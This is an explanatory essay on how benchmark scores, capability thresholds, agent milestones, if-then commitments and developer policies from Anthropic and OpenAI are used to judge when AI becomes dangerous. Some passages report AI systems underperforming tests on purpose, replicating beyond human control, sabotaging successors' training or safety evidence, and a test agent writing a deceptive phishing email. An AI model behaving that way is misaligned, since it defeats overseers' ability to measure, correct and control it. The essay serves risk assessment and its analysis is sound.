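# Capability thresholds and benchmark scores in judging when AI becomes dangerous

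## Benchmarks, agents, thresholds and risk timelines

Benchmark scores and capability thresholds describe how far artificial intelligence has advanced, and people use both to estimate when AI could cause catastrophic harm. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI models. A capability threshold is an ability, such as running a cyberattack without human help, that calls for stronger safeguards once a model has it. Developers publish benchmark scores with nearly every new model and write capability thresholds into their safety policies. Forecasters try to predict when models will reach those thresholds.

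The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from an industry body of leading AI developers, concentrates on three capabilities that could lead to severe harm: helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, automating sophisticated cyberattacks, and doing AI research without people. Automated research is a concern because AI that improves AI could bring on dangerous abilities faster than anyone can prepare for them.

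### How a benchmark produces a score

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a test of expert academic knowledge, is a good example of how a benchmark works. Nearly 1,000 contributors, most of them professors, researchers or holders of graduate degrees, wrote its 2,500 questions, which cover over a hundred subjects. One question asks how many paired tendons a small bone in a hummingbird supports. Another asks for the closed syllables in a verse of a Hebrew psalm. About a quarter of the questions are multiple choice, and the rest need a short answer that matches a known one. The model under test writes out its reasoning and then a final answer. A second model compares that answer with the key, accepting equivalent forms such as a fraction in place of a decimal. The score is the percentage of correct answers, so 8% means about 200 questions right.

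The way the organisers chose the questions also affects the score. They tested each candidate question on several leading models and rejected it if the models could answer it. Out of more than 70,000 logged attempts, about 13,000 questions that the models failed to answer went on to human reviewers. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that the low scores at launch therefore resulted partly from the design, and they warn against reading much into small changes near zero.

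The scoring rule can matter as much as the questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) contains 544 prompts that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on single attempts. When credit required consistent success across a family of four related prompts, the same five averaged 85.8%. The appropriate rule depends on the danger being assessed. An attacker who can retry freely needs only one success in many attempts, while an AI system in sole charge of a laboratory would have to succeed nearly every time.

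Benchmarks also become saturated, which means that models score so high that the test no longer distinguishes between them. Phan and colleagues wrote their exam because leading models had passed 90% on MMLU, an older test of broad academic knowledge. By June 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, regarded GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, as saturated at 94%, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Saturation can come quickly. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Anthropic's Opus 4.5 scored below 10% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, in early 2026, and that its Fable 5 reached 88% by June. Anyone who had tied a warning about AI to a score on that test would have needed a new test within months.

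### Agents and elicitation

When an AI model answers an exam question, a person decides what to do with the answer. An agent is an AI model that works toward a goal over many steps, using tools and acting on the results. It might run a program, read the error message, change the code and run it again, repeating this until it finishes or exhausts its budget. An Anthropic engineer asked Claude Fable 5.2 to design an operating system, starting from an empty folder. According to Anthropic, as reported in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*, the model coordinated more than 1,000 subordinate agents for eight days and produced a system that boots on a laptop.

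Less technical work can take the same form. Ethan Mollick told the same model to launch a business that would earn at least $20,000 in a year for no more than 20 minutes of work a month. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, published in his newsletter One Useful Thing, reports that the model screened 22 ideas, chose a briefing service for people who sell equipment to local governments, and read the public agendas of 201 cities and counties for the first issues. This is one user's anecdote, and a finished plan does not show that the business would earn $20,000. Still, it is hard to see how a short-answer exam could have predicted that the model would get this far. Researchers have built other tests for agents, some of which measure a time horizon, the length of task in human working time that a model completes at a stated success rate.

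A model's performance depends heavily on elicitation, which is the prompts, tools and computing effort that testers use to get its best results. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Fable 5.2 scored 79% on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test, with the standard setup and 97.7% with its developer's own. The standard setup allows a fairer comparison between models, while the higher score is a better guide to what the model can do when skilled people use it.

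For dangerous abilities, the second kind of estimate matters more, because weak elicitation makes a model seem safer than it is. The Frontier Model Forum describes developers who keep versions of their models that rarely refuse requests, on the assumption that determined people will find ways around refusals. It also advises leaving a margin for improvement, because users often discover better prompts and tools in the months after a release, and the original test results become outdated.

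To know what to look for, testers also need a threat model, which is a step-by-step account of how an AI model could lead to a given harm. For example, if experts think that a lack of laboratory skill stops novices from making biological weapons, testers can check whether the AI model makes up for it, perhaps by having it guide a beginner through a harmless procedure. If the experts have picked the wrong obstacle, the AI model can fail the test and still help a novice in some way that nobody examined.

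### Compute, risk and capability thresholds

Rules for AI need a point at which they begin to apply, and there are three common ways to set it.

A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which rules apply to a model. The European Union's AI Act of 2024, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities once its training has used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Compute thresholds are attractive because a developer can count operations before anyone has tested the model. But computation is only a rough measure of ability. As training methods improve, smaller models gain abilities that once needed larger ones, and a large model may be harmless. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) recommends compute thresholds only as a first filter, to pick out models that deserve a closer look.

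A risk threshold is a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reports that in American aviation, the probability of a failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. Britain's nuclear regulator treats a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable and below one in a million as broadly acceptable. Risk thresholds are in principle the best of the three because they directly limit the harm people care about. But aviation regulators can calculate from long records of flights and failures. Nobody has a comparable record of AI catastrophes, so a figure of one in a billion for an AI model would be a guess.

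Capability thresholds fall between the two. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of a model that can provide clear instructions for synthesizing a highly lethal and transmissible pathogen. This ability is more closely tied to harm than a count of operations is, and testers can look for it without estimating how many people would die. Developers have mostly chosen this kind of threshold, often arranged in tiers with stricter safeguards at each level. The Forum calls capability thresholds an effective compromise. The practical argument seems sound, but the Forum has an interest in endorsing them because its members write the thresholds and judge whether their own models have reached them.

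The practical argument does stand without the endorsement: testers can look for an ability today, and nobody can yet calculate the risk.

Ziosi and colleagues are less satisfied with capability thresholds, which they argue capture the possibility of harm but often neglect the circumstances that determine how much risk there is. For example, Anthropic released two products in November 2026 that, according to its *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), are the same underlying model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations must apply for Mythos. Their underlying ability is the same, but the risk from each depends on who can use it and how well the safeguards hold.

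### Risk timelines

A risk timeline is an estimate of when a harm becomes possible or likely, and the two can be years apart. A harm becomes possible when an AI model has the abilities that the threat model requires. It becomes likely when someone with a reason to cause it, or a model acting on its own, can use those abilities against defences too weak to prevent the harm.

For deliberate misuse, the Frontier Model Forum suggests combining the results of tests with the number of potential attackers, their likelihood of pursuing harmful goals and their chance of success. In its simplest form the calculation is:

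expected successful attacks per year = people able to try × share who try each year × chance that an attempt succeeds

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people could attempt an attack, that one in 100 of them tries each year, and that one attempt in 1,000 succeeds. The expected rate is then 0.01 successful attacks a year, or one a century. If a model raises the chance of success to one in 100, the expected rate becomes one a decade. A model that lets novices do expert work would also increase the number of people who could attempt an attack. Benchmark scores may help estimate these changes, but they don't measure how many people want to do harm.

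### What a risk claim is about, and the evidence for it

A forecast of when a model will score 90% on an exam can sound like a forecast of when a model could do the work of a whole research staff, but the two are very different claims. Anyone can settle the exam forecast by running the test. The staff forecast is much harder to settle, since people may disagree about which staff, how much supervision and what standard of work it refers to. But if it came true, research could speed up and a company could need far fewer people to do it. The exam result would not imply either effect without further argument.

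Scores on Humanity's Last Exam have risen very sharply. In early 2025 the best result on the full set of questions was 8%, from OpenAI's o1. In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2%, according to a table in Journal du Net's *Fable 5.2 & Mythos 5.2*. The comparison is slightly uneven because Fable 5.2 could use tools, but tools probably account for only a small part of the rise. An earlier Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, scored 56.8% without tools and 64.7% with web search and the ability to run code, according to hugobowne's summary, *Humanity's Last Exam*.

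Yet neither 8% nor 74.2% measures how a model could affect the world. The organisers prohibited open-ended questions, which leaves out most of what researchers do, and they also prohibited content related to weapons of mass destruction. Phan and colleagues cautioned that high accuracy "would not alone suggest autonomous research capabilities".

Other benchmarks rank the models differently. In Journal du Net's table, Claude Opus 5.5 beats OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the exam by 67.7% to 57.2%. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of autonomous scientific work, GPT-6 Astra leads by 68.1% to 58.7%. Someone judging which model is closer to replacing a scientist would reach opposite conclusions depending on the test they used.

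Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, even though the six included the two top models on its capability index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. This is better evidence about whether AI can replace staff than an exam score is, but the tasks came from one employer, and a model that falls short of that standard could still be dangerous in a narrower field such as hacking.

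A risk claim is about a capability threshold, and a benchmark score is one piece of evidence that a model has or has not reached it. A forecaster who prefers thresholds still needs some way of telling when a model has reached one, so thresholds and benchmarks are not rivals, although people often present them that way.

Benchmarks can work well for screening models that are far from a capability threshold. If a new model scores consistently lower on biology tests than a model that developers have already judged safe, they have good reason to skip a long and expensive trial, provided that testers properly elicited the new model's abilities. A high score is less conclusive. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that inferences from benchmarks become less reliable near a threshold, where a small gain in score may come with a meaningful gain in dangerous ability. Developers then need more direct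 evidence, such as a trial in which novices attempt a safe imitation of the harmful task with and without the model.

Developers need a rule for interpreting even good evidence. When Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.2 had not reached its next biological threshold, Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with the decision but asked what higher score would have changed it. The complaint is fair, because a developer that doesn't set that score in advance can keep treating each new result as not quite high enough.

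## The argument for milestones defined by what an AI agent can do

When people ask how soon AI could cause a catastrophe, they usually have a whole job in mind, such as running a cyberattack from start to finish. Several authors have contributed parts of the reasoning behind this. Put together, it runs as follows:

1. Severe harm requires a chain of steps, and an attempt fails if any essential step fails.
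2. People now supply the steps that AI models cannot do reliably, and few people have both the skill and the wish to cause severe harm.
3. An agent that could supply those steps itself would remove that limit.
4. So the date that matters is when an agent can complete the whole chain, and scores on tests of single steps are a poor guide to that date.

The argument holds up fairly well, though every premise needs some qualification.

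### How far the premises hold

In *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) define extreme risks to include damage on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars, and political disruption such as the outbreak of war between states. Harm of that size is hard to cause. They point out that even well-resourced terrorist groups determined to cause it often fail, which is decent evidence that many things have to go right. They also list nine dangerous capabilities, including hacking, deception, acquiring weapons and long-term planning, and expect the riskiest scenarios to combine several. Some harms don't need so much to go right. A million small frauds could add up to a very large loss, and none of them would require a long chain of steps.

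A skill that a model lacks limits harm only if the skill is also scarce among people. Shevlane and colleagues note that a user can sometimes provide an ability that the model lacks, or hire other people to provide it. If a model cannot pass the puzzle that a website uses to keep out bots, its user can solve the puzzle in seconds, so the gap offers no protection. A lack of laboratory skill is a much better barrier, because few people have the skill and an attacker who recruits one of them risks exposure.

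An agent that overcomes a shortage of skill will still face other obstacles, such as materials, money and well-defended targets. But agents might not be limited in number the way skilled people are. Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, argue that once an AI system can spread outside human control, anyone assessing it has to consider what thousands or millions of copies could do over years. Crude methods such as ransomware and blackmail could then cause serious harm through volume.

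That leaves the claim that scores on single steps are a poor guide to finished jobs. The case for it is largely arithmetic.

### The arithmetic of long tasks

Suppose that a job has n steps, that an agent gets each step right with probability p, and that a mistake at one step makes a mistake at another neither more nor less likely. If every step has to succeed,

chance of finishing the job = p^n

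| Reliability per step | Chance of finishing 10 steps | Chance of finishing 100 steps | Length of job it finishes half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% | 7 steps |
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% | 14 steps |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 693 steps |

If an agent's success rate per step rises from 60% to 90%, it will still finish a 100-step job only about three times in 100,000. A rise from 95% to 99.9% would barely show on a chart of scores, but it would raise the agent's chance of finishing the same job from less than 1% to 90%. So when a test is close to saturation, a small gain in score can mean a large gain in what an agent finishes. A test score isn't the same as reliability per step, since exam questions may be easier or harder than the steps of a real job, but the same pattern could appear in any test made of short, separate tasks.

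The formula applies only when a single mistake ruins the whole task, and in most work it doesn't. Suppose an agent that is 95% reliable at each step notices nine out of ten of its mistakes and retries each of those steps once. Its effective reliability rises to 99.3%, and its chance of finishing 100 steps rises from 0.6% to 48%. If it notices only half of its mistakes, the chance is 7%. An agent could therefore become much more capable just by getting better at checking its work. However, some mistakes don't allow a second try, as when an intruder sets off an alarm and may be locked out.

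Kinniment and colleagues at METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, built four agents from the GPT-4 and Claude models of the time and gave them 12 tasks. The agents carried out many individual steps but consistently failed to overcome difficulties in the complex tasks. In one task, the agent had to obtain a student's Harvard password with a deceptive email. (The student had consented, and the team intercepted the emails.) The agent delegated the background research but left out the fact that the target was at Harvard, and the research described a different person with the same name. The agent did not notice the mistake and wrote a personal invitation based on the wrong person's work. A test of single steps could have given it credit for both the search and the email.

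Errors can also cluster, which makes the formula less accurate. Suppose a model completely misunderstands one job in 20, gets every step of that job wrong, and does all other jobs perfectly. Its average reliability per step is 95%, so the formula predicts that it will finish 0.6% of its 100-step jobs, but it finishes 95% of them. However, it will fail the jobs it misunderstands even if it tries each one ten times, whereas an agent with independent errors and a 37% chance of finishing a job will almost certainly succeed at least once in ten attempts.

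Real systems probably show some of both patterns. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a test in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a set of software memory flaws. With better supporting tools, the same model exploited 71% on its first attempt and 100% with repeated attempts. Evidently, most of its failures could be overcome with better tools or more attempts. The formula is best taken as a warning about interpreting scores, because nobody can forecast an agent's success on a long job from p and n alone.

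### What the proposed milestones include

If a milestone is defined by a job that an AI agent can complete, someone has to choose the job. Researchers have chosen quite different ones, partly because they worry about different things.

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, asks what kind of AI system could take power from people. His milestone has three parts. Advanced capability means outperforming the best humans at tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, hacking, persuasion or military strategy. Agentic planning means using a model of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. Strategic awareness means that this model is good enough to represent the effects of gaining or keeping power over people. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players of Go, plans in Carlsmith's sense but doesn't meet the milestone, because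 its model of the world covers only the game. A language model that writes an excellent business plan on request doesn't meet it either, unless it chose the plan to advance some objective of its own.

The definition fits its threat model closely, but it would be hard to test. Carlsmith did not assume that anyone could easily tell whether a system plans in this way. Two of the definition's three parts concern how a system reaches its decisions, which testers cannot see directly in its results.

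Holden Karnofsky, who has written widely on AI risk, proposed a milestone based only on results: AI that can automate essentially all of the human activities needed to speed up science and technology. It could be one system or many working together, and it need not match people at everything. Karnofsky reasoned that a shortage of human minds limits the rate of invention, and that AI systems able to do all of research, including designing better AI systems, could copy themselves and end that shortage.

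The word "all" is important here because human speed would limit research for as long as people did any of the work. If AI did half of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would go twice as fast. At 90% it would go ten times as fast, and at 99% a hundred times. This supports the focus on the complete job, but it also shows that research could become dangerously fast well before AI could do it alone. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* uses a narrower milestone, the full automation of AI research, and argues that soon afterwards companies could run far more automated researchers than there are leading human ones today.

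Kinniment and colleagues chose a milestone called autonomous replication and adaptation. A system reaches it to the extent that it can do four things without human help:

- make money, for example through freelance work or cybercrime;
- use money or other resources to get more computing power;
- install itself on new machines and make improvements to itself;
- recognise when a strategy is failing and adopt another.

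The last item is the ability to correct errors, which may matter most on the list, judging by the arithmetic. Kinniment and colleagues deliberately left the ability to escape from the developer out of the definition so that the threshold would still be useful if somebody stole or leaked the model. Their agents were far from reaching the threshold in 2023, but that finding is now well out of date. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) had appeared by March of that year, although copying itself is only part of what a system would have to do.

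Other milestones describe general ability without specifying a kind of harm. They are attempts to divide artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as a human at most tasks, into stages. Richard Ngo's *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023) defines a "t-AGI" as a system that beats most human experts on most cognitive tasks when the experts have time t to do each one. A one-second AGI can answer trivia questions and recognise objects, a one-hour AGI can sit exams and diagnose patients, and a one-month AGI can found companies and make scientific discoveries. Ngo judged the systems of 2023 to be one-second AGIs and close to being one-minute AGIs.

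Ngo also gave building a new operating system as an example of work for a one-month AGI. Claude Fable 5.2 has since built one, but that doesn't make it a one-month AGI, since the definition requires success at most tasks of that length. A commenter on Ngo's essay foresaw this difficulty, arguing that spending a month summarising an enormous book is a very different test from spending a month working out how an unfamiliar machine behaves. If that is right, the time a task takes people is only a rough guide to how hard it is for AI.

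*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) separates performance from generality, which the term AGI combines. It rates performance against that of people. An emerging system is at least equal to an unskilled person, a competent one reaches the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an expert one the 90th and an exceptional one the 99th, while a superhuman system outperforms everyone. It also classes each system as narrow or general. A general system's level depends on its minimum performance over most cognitive tasks, so a model that is superhuman at chess and emerging at most other things counts as emerging.

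Morris and colleagues rated autonomy on a separate scale, in which people can use an AI system as a tool, a consultant, a collaborator, an expert that leads the work, or an agent that acts alone. Greater ability makes the higher levels of autonomy possible, but designers and users still decide whether to adopt them. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) illustrates the same point by holding an agent's model, tools and surroundings constant and changing only the user's role. Because of this distinction, Morris and colleagues could say that a system has an ability before anyone deploys it. It also means that reaching a high level of AGI doesn't by itself produce an agent that acts alone.

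They expected full autonomy to arrive late, with exceptional or superhuman general systems. But people already leave agents to work alone for days, although in Hong's tests the leading models still fell short of an employee.

These levels are hard to apply because Morris and colleagues did not say which tasks count or what share of them a system has to master, and they proposed no benchmark. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects that there is no set procedure for changing the levels or tests, so the laboratory that wrote them can revise them at its discretion. Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel, in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), replaced the choice between narrow and general with five degrees of generality. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) builds on the original levels by listing the aspects of human cognition that an AGI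 should match, because existing tests omit some of them and lack good comparisons with people.

The general levels cover too many skills at once to judge danger well. A security team needs to know whether a model is expert at hacking, but the model's general level would not show this if it were mediocre at most other work.

### If-then commitments

A milestone helps with safety only if somebody acts when a model reaches it. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, Carnegie Endowment, 2024) describes a way to arrange this. A developer or regulator commits in advance that if a model has a certain capability, certain protections must be in place, and that development or release will be delayed until they are, if necessary. Karnofsky calls the capability a tripwire.

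His main example is a model that can advise someone on making a chemical or biological weapon. He imagines a malicious person who has a college education but no relevant expertise, with perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend. The model has the tripwire capability if its advice would give that person a substantial chance, for instance more than 10%, of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. The developer may then release the model only in ways that reliably prevent determined users from getting such advice, and must store it where terrorists are highly unlikely to be able to steal it. A developer that cannot do both should not even keep the model.

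People who disagree about when an AI agent will reach a dangerous capability can accept the same commitment to add protections once one does. Those who expect such a model soon get protections soon, and those who expect it in 50 years, or never, give up little beyond the cost of testing.

These milestones are hard to test. Ideally, an experimenter would give novices the model and see whether they could build the weapon, but that would be too dangerous. Karnofsky suggests substitutes, such as laboratory tasks with a harmless organism, or a study in which a human expert plays a future model to show where advice helps most. Most tests in 2024 were simpler, often just questions about chemistry and biology, and these can reassure developers only while models do badly on them. Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* describes how quickly models can start doing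 well. Lab-Bench, a set of biology tests, appeared in July 2024, and by September an OpenAI model had scored 75% on its questions about correcting laboratory instructions, against about 79% for human experts.

According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, 11 other companies adopted similar frameworks after Anthropic published the first in 2023. But the third version of Anthropic's policy, issued in February 2026, abandoned many earlier commitments, including one not to go ahead if doing so would be dangerous. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company justified the change by arguing that following the principle blindly while others competed would not make the world safer. He adds that Karnofsky supported the change and now considers the strategy of making specific commitments a mistake.

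In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky explains that the original hope was to make companies work urgently on protections to avoid the embarrassment of falling short of a published standard. That could work without an unbreakable promise, but a tripwire loses much of its value if the developer can rewrite the consequence as a model approaches the threshold. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* argues that AI has already met, or nearly met, conditions that people might have written in 2020, such as apparently deceptive behaviour, and that companies should therefore pause. Few people wrote those conditions down at the time, so the argument relies on guessing what people would have agreed to.

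### Harm with a person in the loop

Karnofsky's tripwire shows a problem with the argument for autonomous milestones. The model in his example only gives advice, and a person does everything else. If AI counted as dangerous only once an agent could complete the whole chain, this model would not count, even though it could help kill a great many people. AI that never acts would not count either. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) considers systems that offer superhuman insights without pursuing goals. Such systems might avoid some of the risks of autonomous AI, but they would not obviously prevent misuse, because their users would still have goals.

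A defender of the argument can reply that, for deliberate misuse, a person and a model together have to complete the chain. The milestone is then the point at which the model supplies whatever that person lacks. This seems right, but it means the milestone no longer has a single date, because people need different amounts of help. A trained biologist might need help with one step, while a novice needs help with nearly all of them, so successive models become dangerous in the biologist's hands first.

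Misuse by people and harmful action by an AI system itself also need different tests. Barnett and Thiergart, writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, point out that evaluators who study misuse need to find only the abilities that attackers could draw out. A system acting on its own, against its makers' intentions, might use abilities that no human tester had discovered, or perform badly in tests on purpose. A model that passes a test can do at least what the test required, but a failure does not establish the limit of its abilities.

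### Whether there is a natural line

An AI's abilities may grow gradually, with no point at which a safe model becomes dangerous. Ngo prefers a spectrum to a threshold for this reason. Carlsmith doubted that any capability threshold is both necessary and sufficient for the danger he described, and added that the abilities that bring power can change as society and technology change.

Steady improvement in single steps can produce a fairly steep rise in the share of long tasks an agent finishes. Suppose that an agent's errors are independent and that its error rate starts at 5% per step and halves every year. Its chance of finishing a 100-step job would be 0.6% at the start, then 8%, 28%, 53% and 73% over the next four years. The job goes from nearly impossible to likely in a few years, but no single year is the obvious place to set a threshold.

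A threshold can be useful even if it is somewhat arbitrary. Police need a number for the legal alcohol limit, even though nothing special happens to a driver at that exact level. But capability thresholds usually have no number. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) reports the complaint that reasonable observers could disagree about what OpenAI meant by "meaningfully improved assistance" with weapons. Pistillo suggests that standards bodies draw up a common list of precursory capabilities, the components that make up a dangerous ability, and that companies replace their own vague thresholds with this list.

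That would make thresholds easier to check. It would also make them more like benchmarks, with the same danger that success on the components is weak evidence of the full ability. Barnett and Thiergart also warn that the components may not appear first. A single advance could bring the warning sign and the dangerous ability at the same time. Developers can reduce this risk by testing often and acting well before the threshold, but they cannot know how large a margin they need.

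### Whether deployment matters more

In *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that no capability threshold will lead to sudden effects. A new ability changes the economy only after companies build products around it and workers, customers and regulators adapt, which Narayanan and Kapoor expected to take decades. An announcement that someone had built AGI would therefore give businesses and governments no particular reason to act.

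In the more recent *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published in November 2026 with Rishi Bommasani, they concede a good deal about capability. They describe AI as transformative, expect it to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research. They still think the pace of AI's effects will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on capability. They also see a widening gap between AI's performance on verifiable work and on open-ended work. This gap matters for long chains because an agent can only correct mistakes it notices, and mistakes are harder to notice when there is no clear right answer.

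This is persuasive as an account of the economy. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel likewise note that to transform a society, a technology must not only be general but also spread through the economy and lead to further inventions. Morris and colleagues accept that legal or social barriers may keep a capable system from being used, which is one reason they define their levels by a system's potential.

The argument that slow adoption delays AI's effects is less persuasive about catastrophe. An attacker needs only access to a new system, while a hospital may need years to adopt it. Automated AI research would not have to spread through the economy either, since a single company could use it internally. Barnett and Thiergart warn that training and internal use could be enough for a developer to lose control of a misaligned system, one that pursues aims its makers did not intend. In these cases, a new ability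 could have effects soon after it appears.

Institutions still affect whether an attempt succeeds. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan regard society's resilience as the most neglected defence against AI risks. Karnofsky similarly says that biological weapons might remain out of reach, even for people with expert advice, if suppliers sufficiently restricted materials such as synthetic DNA. Such controls can help even if they affect only one step. If an attack has 100 steps, each with a 99% chance of success, a control that cuts one step's chance to 10% reduces the whole attack's chance of success from 37% to about 4%, provided the attacker cannot find a way around it.

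## How developers and governments write thresholds and tiers

A developer that sets a capability threshold has to specify which capability counts and what it will do when a model has it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have each done this in a public policy and revised it at least once. Lawmakers in Europe, California and New York have since written rules that require developers to have such policies, though the rules themselves mostly rely on quantities that are easier to measure than capabilities.

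### Anthropic's four thresholds

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on July 8, has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the threshold for non-novel weapons if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a potentially catastrophic weapon and use it. The threshold for novel weapons is based on a much stronger attacker, a team with millions of dollars and recent graduates of top doctoral programmes. A model reaches it if such a team could use the model in place of a world-leading specialist, one of perhaps a few hundred, to develop and spread a weapon that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19.

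These thresholds call for different kinds of help, so a model could in principle reach either one first. A novice needs guidance on nearly everything, while the expert team lacks one rare skill.

Anthropic's threshold for misaligned systems in high-stakes settings depends on how people use a system as well as on what it can do. A system meets the threshold if it has extensive access to sensitive assets, people rely on it heavily, and it has a moderate ability to pursue goals on its own and conceal its actions. The danger is sabotage that permanently raises the odds of a later global catastrophe. Anthropic expects the problem to arise first inside AI companies, where a system might tamper with the training of its successors or with the evidence about their safety. The same model could meet the threshold there but fall well short of it in a customer-service job, so this threshold partly answers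 the complaint by Ziosi and colleagues that capability thresholds neglect circumstances.

The last threshold covers automated research in fields where fast progress could threaten international security or upset the balance of power. Anthropic gives energy, robotics, weapons development and AI as examples, but for now it tests only for AI research. Its reasons are that AI systems are probably strongest there, that the field is easier to assess, and that faster AI progress could quickly bring on the other dangers.

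For each threshold, Anthropic lists its own plans beside its recommendations for the whole industry. The two lists are similar for non-novel weapons, where its plans include filters on dangerous requests, controls on who may bypass the filters, and rewards for people who find ways around them. They differ widely for automated research, where Anthropic recommends that every developer make a strong argument that nobody, including a team backed by a leading state or the developer's own chief executive, could use or steal its models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself plans ambitious security projects, complete records of critical development work, and published reports with outside review, but it does not guarantee any particular level of safety. It promises to delay development only in certain situations, for example if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a model as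 capable.

### Two tests for automated research

Anthropic will consider the automated-research threshold met if a model passes either of two tests. The replacement test is whether Anthropic's models could fully substitute for all of its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. The speed test is whether AI progress has doubled, or will double, for reasons that probably involve automation.

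The speed test is meant to cover an important case that the replacement test would miss, in which research becomes many times faster but the company still needs people for part of it.

Doubling has a precise meaning in the speed test: as much progress in one year as one would normally see in two. Anthropic measures progress in its example by "effective scaleup", which is the growth in computing power multiplied by the growth in how efficiently algorithms use it. Suppose that in a normal year both grow threefold, so that the effective scaleup is 3 × 3 = 9. Two normal years would give 9 × 9 = 81. A developer that makes progress at double speed therefore achieves an effective scaleup of about 81 in a year, when someone who simply doubled the 9 would expect 18. In general,

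effective scaleup in one year at s times normal speed = 9^s

The test is harder to pass than it sounds, because faster research does not immediately produce more chips and data centres. If computing power still grew only threefold, better algorithms would have to supply the remaining factor of 27, which is three normal years of algorithmic progress. Algorithmic progress would therefore have to triple in speed for overall progress to double. Researchers' productivity might have to more than triple, since, as Anthropic notes, doubling research inputs does not necessarily double the rate of progress.

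Anthropic has rewritten this test twice in 2026. The February version referred to compressing two years of AI progress from the period 2018 to 2024 into one. Some readers thought this could mean doubling researchers' productivity, so in April Anthropic clarified that it meant progress in AI's overall capabilities. In July it addressed the case where AI tools merely prevent a slowdown. Suppose that without AI the effective scaleup would have fallen from 9 to 3 a year, and that AI brings it back to 9. AI has then doubled the speed of progress compared with what it would have been, but under the July wording the threshold is not met, because a steady trend gives no strong reason to expect an acceleration.

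The test now requires progress to be twice as fast as both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. It must also be plausible that automation accounts for much of the increase. Anthropic concedes in its list of changes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". The revisions kept a useful provision that lets a doubling Anthropic expects meet the test, as well as one it observes. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company relied on expectations about future models when it announced in November 2026 that it had met the threshold.

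### OpenAI's High and Critical tiers

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It addresses only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. To qualify, a danger must also be plausible, measurable, not possible in the same way without advanced AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy.

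OpenAI sets two tiers in each field. A model at the High tier significantly increases an existing danger, such as terrorism with known pathogens. A model at the Critical tier creates a new kind of danger. OpenAI requires safeguards for a High model before release and for a Critical model during development, even one it does not plan to release.

In biology, a model is High if it gives meaningful help to someone with basic training who wants to create a known threat. It is Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can use laboratory equipment to produce a biological threat from start to finish without a person. In cybersecurity, a model is High if it automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automates the discovery and exploitation of flaws useful in attacks. It is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended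 critical systems without human help, or can devise and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a goal.

OpenAI rates a model High in self-improvement if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. The Critical tier means fully automated AI research, which OpenAI recognises by either an agent that is superhuman as a research scientist or a sustained fivefold increase in the speed of progress.

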